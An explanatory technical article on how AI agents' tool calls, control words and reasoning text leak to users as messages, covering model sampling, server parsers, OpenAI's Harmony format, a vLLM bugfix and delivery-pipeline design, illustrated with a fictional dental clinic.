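# Tool calls and control text delivered to people as messages: causes, harm and the design of delivery pipelines

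## What happens when a tool call is delivered as a message?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model both to talk to people and to operate other software. The model writes a tool call to request that software perform a named action with given arguments, and a message to tell a person something. Both are text from the same model, and other programs have to sort them before anything reaches a person. A command leak occurs when that sorting fails and a person receives text meant for a program. Usually the requested action is not carried out either.

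Suppose that a dental clinic runs an agent that answers patients by SMS. A patient writes to ask for a later slot, and a few seconds afterwards this arrives:

`move_appointment{"id": 4417, "time": "Tue 14:00"}`

The model chose the right action and booking and a suitable time, but the clinic's calendar never received the request, so appointment 4417 stays at its original time. The patient cannot tell whether the odd text is a confirmation.

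The clinic is fictional, but developers describe the same failure in real systems. In *Qwen model speaking tool call JSON out loud instead of executing*, a forum thread at the voice-software company LiveKit, a developer reports an agent that read aloud its command for ending the call, written in JSON, a common data format. In *Nvidia/llama-3.1-nemotron-nano-4b-v1.1 Tool Calling Issue in n8n*, a user of the automation tool n8n describes a text chat in which the model picked the correct database lookup, but the lookup appeared in the conversation as plain text. Each is one user's account, which is good evidence that the failure happens but not of how often.

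### From model to phone

A reply from the clinic's agent passes through five stages.

1. The model generates raw output.
2. The serving software, which runs the model, turns the raw output into an API response, a reply with named fields that other programs can read.
3. The agent framework reads the response, executes any tool calls in it, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until no calls remain.
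4. The delivery layer, often the clinic's own code, sends the finished text.
5. The messaging service, here SMS, carries the text to the patient.

Normally, the call to move_appointment stops at the third stage. The framework executes it and returns the calendar's response to the model, the model writes "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00", and the patient receives only that sentence. In the failed reply, the command itself passed through every stage and reached the patient. Each stage relies on an assumption about the previous one, and that assumption was wrong at every stage after the first mistake.

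### What the model generates

A language model produces text one token at a time, each continuing everything before it. A token is a numbered unit of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. In an example from *Tool Calling*, a guide by the French AI company Mistral, the words "Hello, how are" might become the numbers 432, 523 and 87, and the model then predicts 75, which stands for "you".

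Most tokens stand for ordinary text, but developers reserve some, called special tokens, to mark structure, such as the end of a message or the start of a tool call. Mistral calls them "control tokens" and gives security as one reason for having them. A user who types the same characters should get ordinary tokens instead of the special one, and so cannot forge the marker.

A developer sees a chat as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant) and some content. A chat template, a formatting recipe that comes with the model, turns that list into the single sequence the model receives and adds the markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that the chat remains "just a sequence of tokens" underneath. The markers can differ even between models built from the same base model, as they do for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B.

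Tool calls are part of the same sequence. Mistral gives the example of a user who asks for 2+2 when the model has a calculator. The sequence opens with a description of the calculator, followed by the question. The model then generates a special token that marks the start of a tool call, the call itself in JSON, and a token that ends its turn. The developer's software computes the sum and appends the result between two more markers, and the model continues with "2+2=4". The call and the answer are in one string, and the special token before the call distinguishes them.

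At this point nothing has happened outside the model. Hugging Face's *Tool use* says that "a model cannot actually call the tool itself." The model writes a request, and other code has to act on it.

### How a call gets its own field

A parser in the serving software searches the raw output for call syntax, the characters or tokens in which a particular model writes its calls. When the parser finds a call, it moves it from the text to the structured call field, a separate part of the API response. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes two versions of this field. In the older interface, it is a list named tool_calls, with an identifier, a function name and arguments for each call. In the newer one, each call is a separate item in the output, with the type function_call.

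In *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, a post on LiveKit's blog, Wilson (2026) compares a good response with a bad one. In the good response, the text field is empty and tool_calls holds a request for the weather in Tokyo. In the bad response, tool_calls is empty and the text field holds the same request in the model's own call syntax. Wilson adds that the same model can score 100% on tool calling behind one provider's server and 0% behind another's. The post gives no test data for those figures, but the mechanism is plain enough, since only one provider has set up a parser for that model.

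Each parser is written for a particular call syntax, and there is no common standard. The *Tool Calling* page in the manual for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, lists more than twenty parsers for different model families, and the operator has to select the right one when starting the server. The Llama 3.2 models put no marker tokens around their calls.

vLLM's parser for the model DeepSeek-V3.1 first checks whether the opening marker of a tool call occurs anywhere in the output. If the marker is absent, the parser returns the entire output as ordinary content. This is correct for a normal chat reply, which has no marker. But the parser does the same with a call whose marker is missing or unfamiliar, so by default it sends a call it fails to recognise towards the person.

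Wilson infers that when a well-formed call appears in the text field, the model usually worked correctly and the serving software dropped the call. NVIDIA is more cautious, probably rightly, in *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, written for its Dynamo serving software. NVIDIA says that model faults and parser faults look the same in the response, and that engineers usually need the raw token stream to tell them apart.

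### Why the later stages pass it on

The agent framework relies on the structured call field to determine whether to run a tool or stop. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the manual for its agent framework, states that if a response contains tool calls, the framework executes them, appends the results and calls the model again. If the response contains text of the expected type and no tool calls, the framework treats that text as the final output and ends the loop. Anthropic documents much the same rule for its agent software.

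In the clinic's case, the call field is empty and there is text, so the framework treats the job as finished. It raises no error and doesn't let the model try again. The strange message and the appointment that wasn't moved both result from one string being put in the wrong field.

A framework could catch stray tool calls by searching the text for them, but LiveKit's deliberately does not. Wilson explains that matching every model family's syntax would be fragile and would interfere with streaming, which passes text on while the model is still generating it.

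The delivery layer then receives a string labeled as a final answer. OpenAI lets developers choose whether to show users every item the agent produced or only the final output. Neither choice would have kept the command from the patient, because the command was the final output. The SMS network wouldn't block it either, since a command is a valid string. On a voice call, the last step is speech synthesis, so the agent in Wilson's example read "call colon finish underscore conversation" aloud to a customer.

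### What can leak, and what can go missing

An agent's output includes text other than commands and answers. Four kinds of text can reach a person by mistake, and the examples here show each as the clinic's patient might receive it.

| Kind of text | What the patient might see | Whom the text is for |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | move_appointment{"id": 4417, "time": "Tue 14:00"} | The calendar software |
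| Control word | NO_REPLY | The software that decides whether to send anything |
| Reasoning | "Patient has cancelled twice. Offer the later slot first." | The model's own next steps |
| Progress note | "Checking the calendar now." | The patient or the clinic's staff, depending on the design |

A control word is ordinary text that the surrounding software treats as an instruction. NO_REPLY is the instruction to send nothing, so if it is delivered as a message, the patient receives the text "NO_REPLY" when they should have received nothing.

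Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In March 2026, a company reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 3 Flash was writing this reasoning as visible text between the steps of browser tasks (*Gemini responds with structured / JSON-like output only when Function Calling is enabled*). In its guide to Harmony, the output format of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) tells developers not to show reasoning to users, because the company did not train it to the same safety standards as final answers.

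Progress notes are harder to classify, because whether one is a leak depends on what the clinic meant to send. The same guide describes preambles, short notes that a model writes before it calls a tool, and OpenAI does intend those for the user. A patient may be glad to get one text that says "Checking the calendar now", but ten in a row would be a nuisance, and a note that names another patient would be worse.

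The opposite error is a lost message, in which text meant for a person never arrives because software mistakes it for something else. Suppose the clinic's manager asks the agent why patients keep getting strange texts, and the answer quotes the marker that opens a tool call. A parser may mistake the quotation for a real call and withhold the rest of the answer. NVIDIA lists a fault of this kind as unresolved in the second generation of Dynamo's parsers. Lost messages are easier to miss than leaks, because a patient who gets half an answer, or none, sees no odd string to report to the clinic.

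### Commands and content on one line

Both failures arise from in-band signalling, the engineering term for carrying commands and content in the same stream, so that one can be mistaken for the other. The best-known case comes from the telephone.

AT&T's long-distance network once controlled its switches with audible tones, which travelled over the same lines as the callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz marked a line as idle. A caller who played that tone into the handset made the distant switch behave as if the call had ended, although the caller was still connected. The caller could then play the tones for a new number and avoid the charge. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right pitch (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). AT&T could alter its tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained as long as voices and commands shared a path. Signaling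 System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate path.

The tones became famous because people used them for fraud, but the clinic's problem is closer to what happened to some innocent callers, who whistled while waiting for an answer, hit 2,600 hertz by chance and cut themselves off.

Schneier, a security specialist, tells the story to explain prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in an email or web page that a model will read. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, draws the same parallel between telephone tones and language models. Prompt injection causes content to be treated as a command. A command leak is the reverse, and it needs no attacker. Schneier sees no way yet to separate commands from data in what a model reads, because much of a model's usefulness comes from changing its behaviour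 in response to data. Separating them in what a model writes is easier, because software can move tool calls to their own field if it recognises them.

### From ReAct to function calling

Early agents had no such field. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) put a few worked examples in a model's prompt and had the model continue their repeating pattern of thought, action and result. For questions that needed Wikipedia, the model could take three actions, each written as formatted text. search[entity] fetched the first five sentences of an article, lookup[string] returned the next sentence containing a given string, and finish[answer] ended the task.

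Yao and colleagues write the agent's possible outputs as Â = A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions and L is all of language. A program carries out items from A, while items from L are thoughts and change nothing outside the model. The model outputs both as text, so the program has to tell them apart by their form. The agent company Letta notes in its history of agent designs that even the signal to stop depended on formatting in the prompt.

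Unlike most current frameworks, ReAct gave its answer as the argument of a command, finish[answer]. This matters for leaks because a stray thought outside the command did not count as an answer. MemGPT, another early design, likewise sent its messages through a tool called send_message. By contrast, under the rule in OpenAI's and Anthropic's manuals, plain text becomes the answer.

OpenAI gave tool calls a separate place in its API in June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 further trained to detect when a request needs a function and to respond with JSON that fits the function's definition. For example, if a user asked to email Anya about coffee on Friday, the model could return a call to send_email, with a recipient and a body, to the developer. Willison called the feature "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern"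 with models trained to carry it out, in a blog note on the announcement titled *OpenAI*.

That description still holds for the part the developer does not see. According to OpenAI's current guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, the company inserts a developer's function definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the prompt, in a syntax the model has been trained on. The model still generates each call token by token, like any other text. Unless the developer marks at least one tool as strict, vLLM's automatic mode does not constrain what the model generates, and the parser looks for calls in the raw text afterwards.

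## Why does a model write a tool call as ordinary text?

Sometimes the model never opens a proper tool call, so the parser has no call to sort. Instead, the model puts the tool's name in the middle of its reply or writes the whole request as JSON in the text. Serving software also misclassifies calls that the model wrote correctly, but that is a separate fault and needs different remedies.

### A transfer that never happened

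The fullest account comes from the forum of Retell AI, a company whose software runs telephone agents. In *Tool-call syntax spoken aloud instead of silently invoking transfer_call/end_call*, Whelan describes an outbound insurance call made by an agent running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The man who answered agreed to speak to an adviser. The agent correctly told him that it would transfer him and asked him to stay on the line, but then it said "functions.transfer_call" aloud.

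The agent kept asking him to stay on the line for several minutes but never transferred him. When he asked for the adviser again, it said "functions.end_call", but the call didn't end properly. He said "No. Hello?", and the agent repeated its goodbye and the name of the command.

Retell's staff checked the logs and attributed the fault to the model, which had access to both tools throughout but wrote their names as text. They suspected a line in the prompt's section on ending calls, which told the model not to "include any function call syntax for the end_call function." A model has to write call syntax to use a tool, so banning the syntax might discourage the tool call itself. Retell suggested replacing the ban with a positive instruction to say goodbye and then invoke the tool.

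Whelan objected that the transfer had leaked before the agent reached the end of the call. Whelan also said the fault had now affected three client accounts after about 18 months without it. Retell replied that the model may have applied the ban to the transfer tool too, and that nothing had changed on Retell's side.

The order of events is weak evidence against Retell's explanation, because a model normally receives its whole prompt before every reply, including the instructions for the end of the call. The fault's appearance in three accounts is harder for Retell to explain, unless all three prompts contained the same line. Whelan had also rewritten the prompts after an earlier incident to make tool use silent. If the suspect line dates from that rewrite, it can't have caused the earlier incident. And a Retell employee said at the outset that the fault was occurring more often than usual,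 which is odd if one customer's wording was causing it.

Whelan then tried prompt changes recommended by Retell's "co-pilot" feature and reported that the feature seemed to have solved the problem. Whelan doesn't list the changes, and nobody ran the old and new prompts side by side. The case is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can write a tool's name instead of calling the tool, though it gives little evidence of why.

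### One token decides

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, a paper on software that controls the format of a model's output, describe how a model picks each token. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and a sampler draws one token from that distribution.

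After "stay on the line", the next token could be the marker that opens a tool call or the one that ends the turn. Most of the other candidates are ordinary text, including the first piece of the word "functions". If the sampler draws that piece, the model continues from it, and "functions." is likely to be followed by a tool's name. The prompt, the conversation so far and the model's training all affect the probabilities. Each proposed cause of these leaks would make the wrong token slightly more probable. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can work a hundred times and then fail.

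### A count from a benchmark

Most of the evidence consists of single incidents, but one benchmark includes a count. In November 2026, *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on the same 24 invented tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey or matching invoices to orders. Each model attempted the tasks under several conditions, for 72 episodes per model and 1,080 in all. The models could act only through tools and had to end each episode by calling one named `finish`. If a model replied with text and no recognised call, the episode ended without a reminder. The researchers classified these final replies by content.

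The model labelled L14 is a compressed version of NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, served by Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. It completed none of the tasks, and 64 of its 72 episodes ended in a text reply without a recognised tool call. In 60 of those 64, the text was a tool call in an XML-like format that Ollama did not parse. In the other four, it was JSON arguments with no tool name. Ollama did parse the calls in 202 of the model's 277 replies (73%).

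Zhu and colleagues attribute this result mainly to an incompatibility between the model's format and that version of Ollama's parser. This is partly right, since a parser that accepted both formats would have caught many of the stray calls. But the parser stayed the same while the format changed from one reply to the next, so the switching came from the model. Many of the XML-like calls also stopped after the function name or a single parameter, and the four JSON replies named no function, so a more tolerant parser might not have recovered every call.

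Across the fifteen models, 165 episodes ended with a text reply. Only three of those replies were unparsed calls from models other than L14, and all three came from one small model by Liquid AI. The figures for L14 therefore describe one compressed model on one version of one server, and are weak evidence of how often agents in general leak.

### Tool names and examples in the prompt

A model can copy a tool's name or a sample call from its prompt. Retell AI's *Prompt Engineering Guide* recommends that developers refer to tools by their exact names, and its examples put the names in backticks, which mark code. Whelan, also relying on Retell's documentation, had removed the backticks after the first incident, but the leaks continued, so backticks were at most part of the cause in that case.

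Customers of Vapi, another company that runs voice agents, have described similar leaks. In *Vapi bug speaking tool call outloud instead of exe*, Jessica posted a log in which OpenAI's API returned a policy lookup as a JSON string in the text field. Vapi passed the string to its speech provider, so the agent spoke the call and only executed it later. Another participant blamed prompting for JSON output, but Jessica replied that the agent was not in JSON mode and that the tool worked most of the time. Vapi advised stating more clearly in the prompt when to call the tool, and telling the model to call it silently. In a second thread, *Agent is speaking the tool call out loud*, an agent read out its transfer instructions and the destination number. A user recommended telling the model never to mention its tools, but nobody in the thread reported whether this helped.

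This advice conflicts, since Retell traced a leak to a prohibition in the prompt and the Vapi user recommended adding one. In *Agent intermittently exposes raw tool call JSON during live calls*, Adeel had already forbidden JSON and tool payloads in the prompt when a car dealer's agent put a series of vehicle lookups into its replies. Prohibitions may backfire, because a ban on call syntax has to mention it, but nobody in these threads compared two prompts on the same calls. A developer can reasonably try changing the wording, but has no good reason to rely on it.

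### Earlier calls in the conversation

ReAct worked because a language model tends to continue a repeating pattern in its prompt. The same tendency can cause leaks when the conversation history contains earlier tool calls as plain text.

The clearest example involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often use through chat apps such as Telegram. CoClaw's *Model outputs '[Historical context]' / tool-call JSON instead of a normal reply*, a guide on an independent help site, describes users who received a note saying that "a different model called tool", followed by the tool's name and arguments and an instruction not to mimic the note's format. The wording suggests that when a conversation moves from one model to another, OpenClaw adds this note to the history as a plain-text substitute for the first model's calls. The second model then reproduced the note, including that instruction.

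CoClaw's guide blames models and providers with unreliable support for tool calls and recommends switching to another model. It gives no test results, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. It is better evidence of copying, because it is hard to see where else a model would have found that sentence.

In *The agent saying words like*, Ankita describes a voice agent on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that sometimes said "tools_output" during a tool call and then repeated it at every later tool call. A model imitating its own earlier output would produce that pattern, but so would any fault that lasted for the whole session. The insurance call is also consistent with imitation. Once the agent had said "functions.transfer_call", its transcript contained an example of a command written as speech, and two more followed. The transcript also contained the handoff sentence and the name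 of the transfer tool, with no error after them, which may be why the agent carried on as if the transfer had begun.

### Formats learned in training

A model may also have learned several ways to write a call, only one of which the server recognises. L14's alternation between two formats is the best-documented example, and customers' logs from OpenAI's models contain similar evidence.

fred1, in *Agent is reading back some Retell state transition details randomly*, had run an ordering agent on GPT-4 for close to a year. Within a day of trying GPT-5.2, the agent read out "to=functions.transition_to_confirm_submit_order" to a customer, surrounded by scraps of Hindi and Chinese. In another call it produced a JSON object with a list named tool_uses and a field named recipient_name. Jessica's log from Vapi contains the same two names in the same arrangement. Retell and Vapi are separate companies,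 and what the two cases share is OpenAI's models. The format therefore probably came from OpenAI's training or hidden instructions, and not from anything that either customer wrote.

The prefix "functions." in both the Retell and Vapi logs suggests the same thing, because OpenAI's published Harmony format also addresses calls with "to=functions." before the tool's name. Harmony labels such passages "commentary", and one of the stray Hindi words in fred1's log means "comment". That could be a coincidence, but the text looks like a garbled attempt at the proper format.

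Adeel's agent, which according to Retell also ran on GPT-5.2, used another format, with fields named tool and args. Retell called this a known behaviour of that model and suggested a better tool description or a switch to a model such as GPT-4.1. Another customer in the thread said that going back to an earlier model had fixed the same fault. But GPT-4.1 spoke its commands on Whelan's insurance call, so switching to it may not fix the fault. An earlier model may also handle orders less well, since fred1 had found GPT-5.2 better at moving between the steps of an order.

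### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding sets the probability of some tokens to zero, whereas a prompt can only shift probabilities. Before each token is sampled, the software checks which tokens a formal grammar allows next and sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the sampler can't pick those tokens. For example, if the definition of move_appointment requires an integer ID, the clinic's agent can't write the patient's name after `{"id":`.

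A chat agent must also be able to write ordinary sentences, so the grammar can't require a tool call from the first token. In Li and colleagues' system, the model can write freely at first while the software checks for registered tags, such as the one that opens a call to a weather tool. When the model completes a tag, the software applies the grammar for that tool's arguments, then allows free text again after the call. *Structural Tag Usage*, in the manual for the same software, XGrammar, recommends this arrangement for automatic tool choice, where the model decides whether to call a tool.

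The free-text mode would allow the words "functions.transfer_call" unless someone had registered them as a tag. Constrained decoding of this kind makes a call well formed once the model has started it, but doesn't make the model start one.

Strict schemas have the same limit. OpenAI promises that arguments will fit the developer's definition "when the model emits a function call", and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* likewise guarantees only a tool's inputs. Some servers may not enforce even this for every request. According to NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, Dynamo now applies such grammars by default, but some requests with automatic tool choice may remain unconstrained, depending on the parser and the schema.

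A model can also write a marker that looks right but consists of several ordinary tokens instead of the one special token. According to XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning*, the grammar accepts either version by default, but a parser that looks for the special token's number will miss the spelled-out one. Developers can require the special token, but only for five of the supported model formats. Without that option, a call can satisfy the grammar and still end up in the text.

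### Forcing a call, and what it costs

Developers use a setting called tool choice to control whether the model may answer in plain text. The names vary a little between providers, but these are the main options.

| Tool choice | Can the model reply in plain text? | What the setting guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Yes | No particular format |
| Automatic, with strict tools | Yes | Arguments that fit the schema, if the model opens a call |
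| Required | No | At least one call |
| Named tool | No | A call to that tool |
| None | Yes, always | No structured tool calls |

Forcing a tool call removes the random draw that went wrong on the insurance call. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, its API forces a call by writing the beginning of the model's reply, so the model can't explain itself first, even if the developer asks it to. vLLM forces a call through constrained decoding. The developer gets a call that software can parse, "not a high-quality one," according to vLLM's manual, so a forced call can still move the wrong appointment.

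Requiring a call on every turn rules out plain replies. The clinic's agent, for example, could not answer "thanks" with "You're welcome" unless one of its tools sent messages. A developer can instead force a call only when the program's state already shows that one is due. Retell's "Conversation Flow" agents go further by letting the developer's flowchart determine when a tool runs. Retell AI recommends this design for agents that use five or more tools or behave inconsistently with a single prompt.

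Some of the strongest models don't allow forced tool calls. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview rejects them with an error, and Anthropic advises developers to rely on prompting instead, which brings back the uncertainty that forcing was meant to remove. Anthropic also doesn't allow forced calls with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Databricks' *Function calling* lists forced tool selection as unsupported for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's current guide still documents both required and named calls.

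Turning tools off can also cause problems. Dynamo can ban the markers that open a call while leaving the tool descriptions in the prompt, which saves computation. NVIDIA warns that the answers may then contain awkward phrasing or "tool-like fragments", because the model still has the tool descriptions but can't complete a call. This lends some support to Retell's diagnosis. A ban in a prompt is much weaker than a ban on tokens, but both hinder the model from properly calling a tool that its prompt describes.

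### How rare failures add up

With automatic tool choice, then, some chance of a leak usually remains on every call. If that chance is p, and the calls are independent, the probability of at least one leak in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the clinic's agent leaks on 0.5% of its tool calls and makes 100 calls a day. Over two days, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 139th call. To keep the two-day chance below 1%, the clinic would need a leak rate below about 1 in 20,000 calls. The 0.5% rate is an assumption, since none of these companies has published a rate for its live calls.

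The same formula explains why developers keep calling the fault intermittent. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a trial of 20 calls has a 90% chance of showing no failures. A short run without failures after a change of prompt or model is therefore poor evidence that the fault is fixed.

Long tasks are more likely to fail, because one leak can end them. L14 produced a parseable call in 73% of its replies, and the reference solutions to its tasks took 10 to 18 tool calls. If the model attempted one call per reply and the failures were independent, it would produce ten parseable calls in a row about 4% of the time.

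Real failures are probably not independent. If a model imitates its own first leak, leaks will cluster in a few conversations. At the same average rate, fewer patients would receive a stray command, but those who did would tend to receive several, like the man on the insurance call.

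## How can software misfile output that the model wrote correctly?

A model can write a correct tool call that the patient still receives as a text message, because of a fault in the software between the model and the phone. Rewording the prompt won't fix that fault. Sometimes the server has no parser for the model's format, and sometimes it has one but another rule sends a command, a piece of reasoning or a progress note to the wrong place.

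### The same model behind two servers

In a July 2026 post for LiveKit, Wilson names Google's Gemma 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the open-weight models whose tool calls work on some servers and fail on others. The servers may run the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) and differ only in their parsers. The published tool-calling scores that led a developer to choose the model may still be accurate, because the testers used a server with a working parser.

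Gemma 4 opens a tool call with a marker, then writes the word "call", a colon, the tool's name and the arguments in braces. It uses a special marker where JSON would have a quotation mark, so a parser built for ordinary JSON finds none. The agent that said "call colon finish underscore conversation" was probably reading out Gemma's format, which begins that way. Nemotron 3 uses XML-like tags instead.

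Wilson advises developers to stop adjusting prompts and tool definitions once a complete call appears in the text field. This is good advice when every stray call has the same format, but a parser for one format will miss some calls from a model that switches between two, as the compressed Nemotron model did in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark.

OpenAI's hosted models probably work reliably because OpenAI runs both the model and the software that reads its output. Wilson argues, less convincingly, that OpenAI's models seem to work everywhere because they write OpenAI's own JSON format, so a server has nothing to translate. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write calls in the Harmony format, which does need translating. Wilson reports that gpt-oss works on Groq, Cerebras and Amazon's Bedrock because each provider supplies a Harmony parser. Anyone who runs gpt-oss on vLLM still has to select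 a parser at start-up for the developer's own functions.

Wilson offers three remedies: change provider, configure the parser, or use the provider's own API, because its OpenAI-compatible one often supports new formats later. LiveKit sells access to models on its own servers, so it has an interest in the first. Wilson says that a version of Gemma 4 that fails with another provider does very well in LiveKit's tests, but gives no scores and doesn't name the other provider. Developers can test a provider themselves by sending a single request with one tool attached and checking which field the call lands in.

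### Why reasoning models need two parsers

Nemotron 3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and its tool call may come after the reasoning or even inside it. The server then needs one parser to separate the reasoning and another to extract the call. In vLLM, the operator sets each parser separately and has to choose the right one for the model family. A parser's name may not match that family. The right tool-call parser for Nemotron 3, for example, is often one named after a Qwen coding model.

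Suppose the clinic's agent runs on such a model. It reasons that the patient has cancelled twice, then calls move_appointment. These are the likely results if the delivery layer sends whatever is in the text field.

| Parsers in use | What the patient receives | What happens to the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Both | "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00." | It moves |
| Reasoning parser only | The raw command | It stays where it was |
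| Tool-call parser only | The reasoning, perhaps followed by a confirmation | It may or may not move |
| Neither | The reasoning and the raw command | It stays where it was |

Wilson says that tool calling fails if either parser is missing, but that is probably too strong for the third row. vLLM's parser for DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, looks for the opening marker anywhere in the output, so it could find a call that follows unseparated reasoning. The appointment would then be moved, but the patient would also read the clinic's private remarks about cancellations.

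A tool call inside the reasoning is harder to notice. The reasoning parser may remove the call with the surrounding text, and if the framework hides reasoning, the patient sees nothing wrong even though the appointment is not moved. Developers describe such models to LiveKit as good at conversation but unable to call tools. Conversation needs only the text field, so it can work normally when the rest of the parsing is broken.

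For voice agents, Wilson recommends turning reasoning off, since it also delays the reply. LiveKit's own service removes tagged reasoning from streamed text before speech synthesis, so the caller doesn't hear it. The service doesn't catch a tool call that the server failed to put in the structured field, because LiveKit has chosen not to search text for tool calls.

### Parser errors without a strange message

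A parser can also recognise a call but misread it. Red Hat, a software company whose engineers work on vLLM, lists four errors that often go unnoticed. In one, the parser expects the wrong tags and misses the call. The other three can make an action go wrong without leaking any of the call's text into a message.

- **Different labels.** One model puts its values under "arguments" and another under "parameters". A parser that expects the first label may pass on an empty set of values, and the tool runs with the wrong input.
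- **Several calls at once.** A parser built for one call per response may keep the first and drop the rest. If a parent asks the clinic to move two children's appointments, only one moves.
- **Values from the reasoning.** A parser may take arguments from the reasoning instead of the call. If the model considered Monday, rejected it and then requested Tuesday, the clinic's calendar could receive Monday.

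In all three cases the framework finds a valid entry in the structured call field and executes it. The model may then write a fluent confirmation of something that didn't happen. Later steps build on the error, and Red Hat points out that usually nobody checks each step an agent takes.

Red Hat gives no incidents or rates for these errors, so its list doesn't show how often they occur. They are plausible, though, because each is a simple mismatch between two formats. Red Hat also warns that a parser can stop working when an operator replaces the model or when an update slightly changes the model's format. Neither change necessarily causes an error message, so an agent that worked last month may stop moving appointments after routine maintenance.

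### How Harmony labels each passage

Some formats label more than tool calls. Harmony, which OpenAI published with gpt-oss in August 2025, divides the model's output into messages. Each message has a header that indicates its purpose, followed by the content. Seven special tokens mark this structure.

| Marker | Token number | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200006 | A message begins, and its header follows |
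| Channel | 200005 | The name of an output channel follows |
| Constrain | 200003 | The data type of a tool call's input follows |
| Message | 200008 | The header is over, and the content follows |
| End | 200007 | The message is complete |
| Call | 200012 | The model wants to call a tool, so generation stops |
| Return | 200002 | The reply is complete, so generation stops |

OpenAI's guide lists 36 token numbers that a model might generate when someone asks for 2 + 2. The prompt already ends with the start marker and the word "assistant", so the output begins partway through a header, with 200005, 35644 and 200008. The middle number stands for "analysis", the output channel for reasoning. The 18 tokens after the header are the reasoning, which notes that this is simple arithmetic, and 200007 ends the message.

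The model then starts another message with 200006 and the token for "assistant". This time 200005 is followed by 17196, the token for "final", which is the channel for answers. The eight tokens of "2 + 2 = 4." come after 200008, followed by the return marker. Only those eight tokens are for the user. Software has to remove the other 28, which are reasoning, labels and markers.

A tool call also needs a recipient, which the model writes in the header as "to=" followed by the tool's name. The header usually also names the commentary output channel and gives the data type as JSON. The content is only the arguments, followed by the call marker. The recipient may appear beside the role or after the channel name, so a parser has to accept both positions.

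In Harmony, the clinic's agent might produce these four messages, the last one after the calendar has returned its result.

| Output channel | Recipient | Content | Closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| analysis | None | "Patient wants a later slot. Tuesday at 14:00 is free." | End |
| commentary | None | "I'll move your appointment now." | End |
| commentary | functions.move_appointment | {"id": 4417, "time": "Tue 14:00"} | Call |
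| final | None | "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00." | Return |

Of the two commentary messages, the first is a preamble, which OpenAI intends for the user, and the second is for the calendar. The model normally calls built-in tools, such as the web browser, in analysis but occasionally does so in commentary, which complicates matters further.

Software that delivers analysis text as a message can harm the reader as well as confuse them, because OpenAI holds this text to a lower safety standard than final answers and warns that it may contain harmful content.

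### Two opposite errors in vLLM

vLLM's code for Harmony made mistakes in both directions. A contributor corrected them in pull request 32114, a proposed change that other developers review before it joins the main program. thepushkarp (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix Harmony preamble visibility in Responses API*, uses the example of a model that writes "I'll search for the weather in SF." and then calls a search tool with the input `{"query": "weather in SF"}`. Both passages are in commentary, but only the second has a recipient.

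vLLM offers two interfaces modelled on OpenAI's, the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API. For Chat Completions, the code built the visible text from every message that met the condition `channel != "analysis"`. The search input met it, so it appeared in the text field. Unlike the clinic's failed command, this call may still have run, because a separate parser extracts tool calls. A person could have received both the stray JSON and a correct weather report.

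For the Responses API, the code classified the preamble as hidden reasoning, so the user never saw it. In streaming, the code produced no output for the preamble's tokens. So the same model output could leak through one interface and lose text through the other.

A third fault kept the model from writing some preambles. When a developer had defined no custom tools, vLLM removed commentary from the list of valid output channels in the model's instructions, so a model with only built-in tools had no permitted place for a preamble. thepushkarp noticed that the other fixes would have had no effect in such sessions, and restored commentary to the list. Late in the work, thepushkarp also found that the streaming code could show commentary meant for the browser tool, and added a check for a recipient there too.

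The pull request contains the code, examples of output before and after the change, and new tests. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a user's report, although it doesn't show how many people received stray JSON. The corrections covered six code paths in three files. Another contributor remarked on how much sorting logic the two interfaces duplicated, and this duplication gave developers more places to make the same mistake.

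The project merged the change on 25 February 2026, about six weeks after thepushkarp opened it. thepushkarp warned that the change would alter what existing applications receive, since it moves preambles from the reasoning field to the visible text. If the clinic sends its patients everything in the text field, they could start getting "I'll move your appointment now." as well as the confirmation after a vLLM upgrade.

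### Why the rule needs both labels

The clinic's four messages show why filtering by output channel alone could not have worked. The preamble and the command are both in the commentary channel, but only the preamble should reach the patient. A filter based only on the channel would either deliver both or block both.

The recipient isn't enough by itself either. The private reasoning and the final answer both lack one, and only the answer is for the patient. A correct rule therefore uses both labels. If c is the output channel and r is the recipient, then

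show(c, r) = (r = none) and (c = commentary or c = final)

Messages with a recipient go to the code that handles tool calls, and analysis without a recipient goes to the reasoning field. vLLM's old Chat Completions filter broke this rule by showing commentary that had a recipient. A filter that shows only final text makes a different mistake, because it hides commentary without a recipient. thepushkarp's rule gives the same result as the formula for every combination that OpenAI describes. vLLM's later streaming code checks that commentary has no recipient before showing it.

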